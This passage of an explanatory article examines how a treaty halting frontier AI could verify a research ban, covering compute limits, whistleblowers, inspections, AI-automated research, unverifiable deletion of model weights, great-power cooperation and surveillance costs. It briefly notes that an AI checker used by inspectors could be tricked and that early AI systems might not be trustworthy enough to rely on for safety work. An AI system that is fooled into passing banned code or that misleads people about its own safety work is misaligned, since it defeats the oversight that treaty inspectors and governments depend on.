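The five-minute figure is almost certainly too pessimistic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that several of the most important improvements help small and large training runs by different amounts, so a rate measured on large models may not apply to tiny ones. Some of the measured gains may also come from training small models on the answers of larger ones, and those gains would run out if nobody trained larger models. But the low rate isn't a safe assumption either, because progress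 is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of progress at the low rate. Developers might also get round the limit by changing how or where they train, or by inventing a kind of AI that needs far less computation.

The treaty's technical body could respond by lowering the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could do so immediately for 30 days, after which both the United States and China would have to agree. But if the limits kept falling, they would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore reluctantly conclude that a long halt has to restrict research as well as chips.

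### Checking a ban on research

Developing a new idea in AI takes much less equipment than training a large model. Scher reports that Peter Barnett, a colleague at MIRI, found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in the models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half of what the treaty would let anyone own unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

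However, the other half of the innovations took more computing power. Practitioners also say many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team with eight chips could therefore produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell which were good.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support a research ban. Eight are aimed at secret projects, twelve at known organisations, five at chips that inspectors already monitor, and three at keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 would not really check anything; one of these is to have national leaders declare that taking part in banned research is a serious offence.

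Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Inspectors might visit suspicious sites at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but no country has ever used that right, which weakens the precedent.

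At known companies, inspectors could use AI systems to check whether code broke the rules without seeing the code itself, which would protect trade secrets. They would have to trust the AI system, and somebody might trick it. Inspectors could also check every training run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still make a discovery, but it could not use it on the world's largest computers without exposing itself.

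Another proposal is to review papers before publication. The NSA tried this with cryptography, but authors took part voluntarily and the main results were already public. A compulsory version would work better but would revive the constitutional objections the Justice Department raised in 1978.

Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced. The length of the delay depends heavily on this figure. By a rough calculation, if progress slows in proportion to effort and 10% of the effort continues, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations would take about 42 years to fall below the 10²² threshold at the low rate of progress, and about 11 years at the high one.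 If only 1% of the effort continued, even the high rate would take more than a century.

The calculation is probably too favourable, since the people who carried on might include some of the best, and ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as much progress. Still, it suggests that a research ban could make a halt last for decades rather than one year or four, even if many people broke the ban.

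The ban would also need a definition of forbidden research, which Scher deliberately leaves open. The suspended tuberculosis studies are an example of what can go wrong when officials have to apply a vague definition.

### When AI does the research

Bans on research are easier to enforce if few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough to interview. Having so few capable people will help enforcement less as AI systems take over the work.

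In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, as Reason reports. That research is still well short of full automation, and Anthropic has enormous computing power, which a small group in hiding would not. But if AI let each researcher do ten times as much, even a ban that stopped nine-tenths of them would leave as much research going on as before.

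How far this could go depends on whether a shortage of ideas or a shortage of chips to test them on slows research more. Scher notes that nobody outside the companies knows which. If chips are the main constraint, a secret team with clever AI systems but little hardware would still progress slowly, and chip monitoring would remain effective.

The more serious change for verifiers is that a secret project would no longer need many people. At present it needs both experts and chips, and experts can resign, talk to friends or claim a reward for reporting their employer. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, so it has far fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher considers undetected data centres the most difficult problem for this reason. One advantage of automation for inspectors is that reading everything an AI system writes raises fewer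 legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes.

One possible answer is to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting code to 5% of the training data. This would be expensive, since programming is one of the most profitable uses of AI. Also, nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

The draft treaty lets companies keep running existing models because, in 2025, its drafters considered those models safe enough. They warned that if a model could do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained it. METR's estimate suggests that the leading models are at least approaching that point, so a treaty signed now might have to be considerably more intrusive than the draft.

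METR's work also shows that inspection can conflict with secrecy. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Treaty inspectors would need to see the same kind of evidence, and some of them would work for a rival government.

### What governments could not take back

Barnett lists 15 developments that would make a later halt harder and judges how far governments could reverse each one. Four look reversible and are mostly political, such as a refusal to accept inspectors or the lobbying power of AI companies. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips. Barnett considers the other five almost impossible to reverse. Two are advances in method, and three concern dangerous models that already exist.

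A leading model takes far fewer chips to run than to train, and the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. A government therefore has to watch far more hardware to contain a dangerous model than to prevent its training.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because other governments would have no way to confirm that every copy was gone. Developers make many copies during normal training, on different chips and at different stages, and a developer could secretly keep one much more easily than an outsider could steal one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The American bill, which would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, faces the same problem. Even if the department destroyed every copy, it might not be able to convince China that it had.

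Nobody knows in advance which model will be too dangerous to exist, or how many untracked chips are too many. Barnett therefore recommends steps that would keep a halt possible without starting one. Governments could trace existing chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip factories concentrated in a few places, and make developers disclose what their models can do. These steps are much less burdensome than the treaty, and a government that doubted the need for a halt could still take them. They would also help with ordinary export controls. It makes sense to begin with the hardware because political attitudes can change within months, while chips and weights stay where they are.

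Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI, which has argued for a halt for years, so their agreement with each other is not independent confirmation. But most of the difficulties they describe count against their own proposal.

### Would rivals agree?

The treaty depends on two governments, and neither supports it. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, but expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the risk. They propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for a similarly limited agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

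Cold War treaties give some reason for hope. Under START I, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. But each side could keep up to 6,000 deployed warheads, so hiding a few more would have gained either side very little. A government that secretly built a superintelligence it could control might gain a decisive advantage, so both the temptation to cheat and the fear that others were cheating would be greater than under START I.

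The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. Nuclear arms control can tolerate four such failures, but if the AI treaty's drafters are right about superintelligence, a single failure would defeat that treaty's purpose. Still, a treaty that broke down after 15 years would have given researchers 15 years, which might be enough if they used the time well.

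A country might also leave the treaty openly, with its chips still in their data centres and ready to use. In about three weeks, 100,000 H100s running at a realistic training speed could perform the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-5. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE are meant to provide more than twice that capacity. Scher and colleagues considered having all AI chips destroyed, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this so that people could keep using existing AI, and they rely instead on other members to intervene quickly.

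Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would also be worried enough to punish violators. This is plausible for the governments that wrote the treaty, but less so for countries that joined to get chips or avoid sanctions. The treaty would depend on their cooperation too.

### Surveillance and lost benefits

To enforce a research ban, governments would have to watch thousands of people who had committed no crime. The measures Scher lists include monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure offices that ban personal phones, undercover operations, and lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

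Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who expects it in fifty years, or never, would be accepting the surveillance now to prevent a tyranny that might not come. The treaty would also concentrate power, since two governments would decide what AI every other country could build.

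The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objects to the American bill because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). The treaty would preserve some of these benefits, because people could keep using today's models and the technical body could exempt medical tools and self-driving cars. But it would prevent the benefits of better general-purpose models, which might be the largest. Investors who had paid for data centres to train such models would also lose a great deal of money, and the United States would give up its lead in AI.

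The drafters do not deny these costs. They point out that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. The argument is strong if that estimate is roughly right and a halt would remove most of the danger. It is much weaker for someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand, or who thinks researchers will learn little about controlling powerful AI while building it is banned.

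Some people hope that a shorter, less burdensome pause of a few years would be enough, because AI systems could work out how to make their successors safe. Scher and colleagues answer that the early systems might be unable to solve the problem, or might not be trustworthy enough for people to rely on their solution. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but prefer to prepare for a long one, which leaders could later cut short. Under their proposed treaty, however, the United States and China would both have to agree to raise the limits. If one decided that AI had become safe and the other did not, the first would have to keep waiting or leave the treaty.
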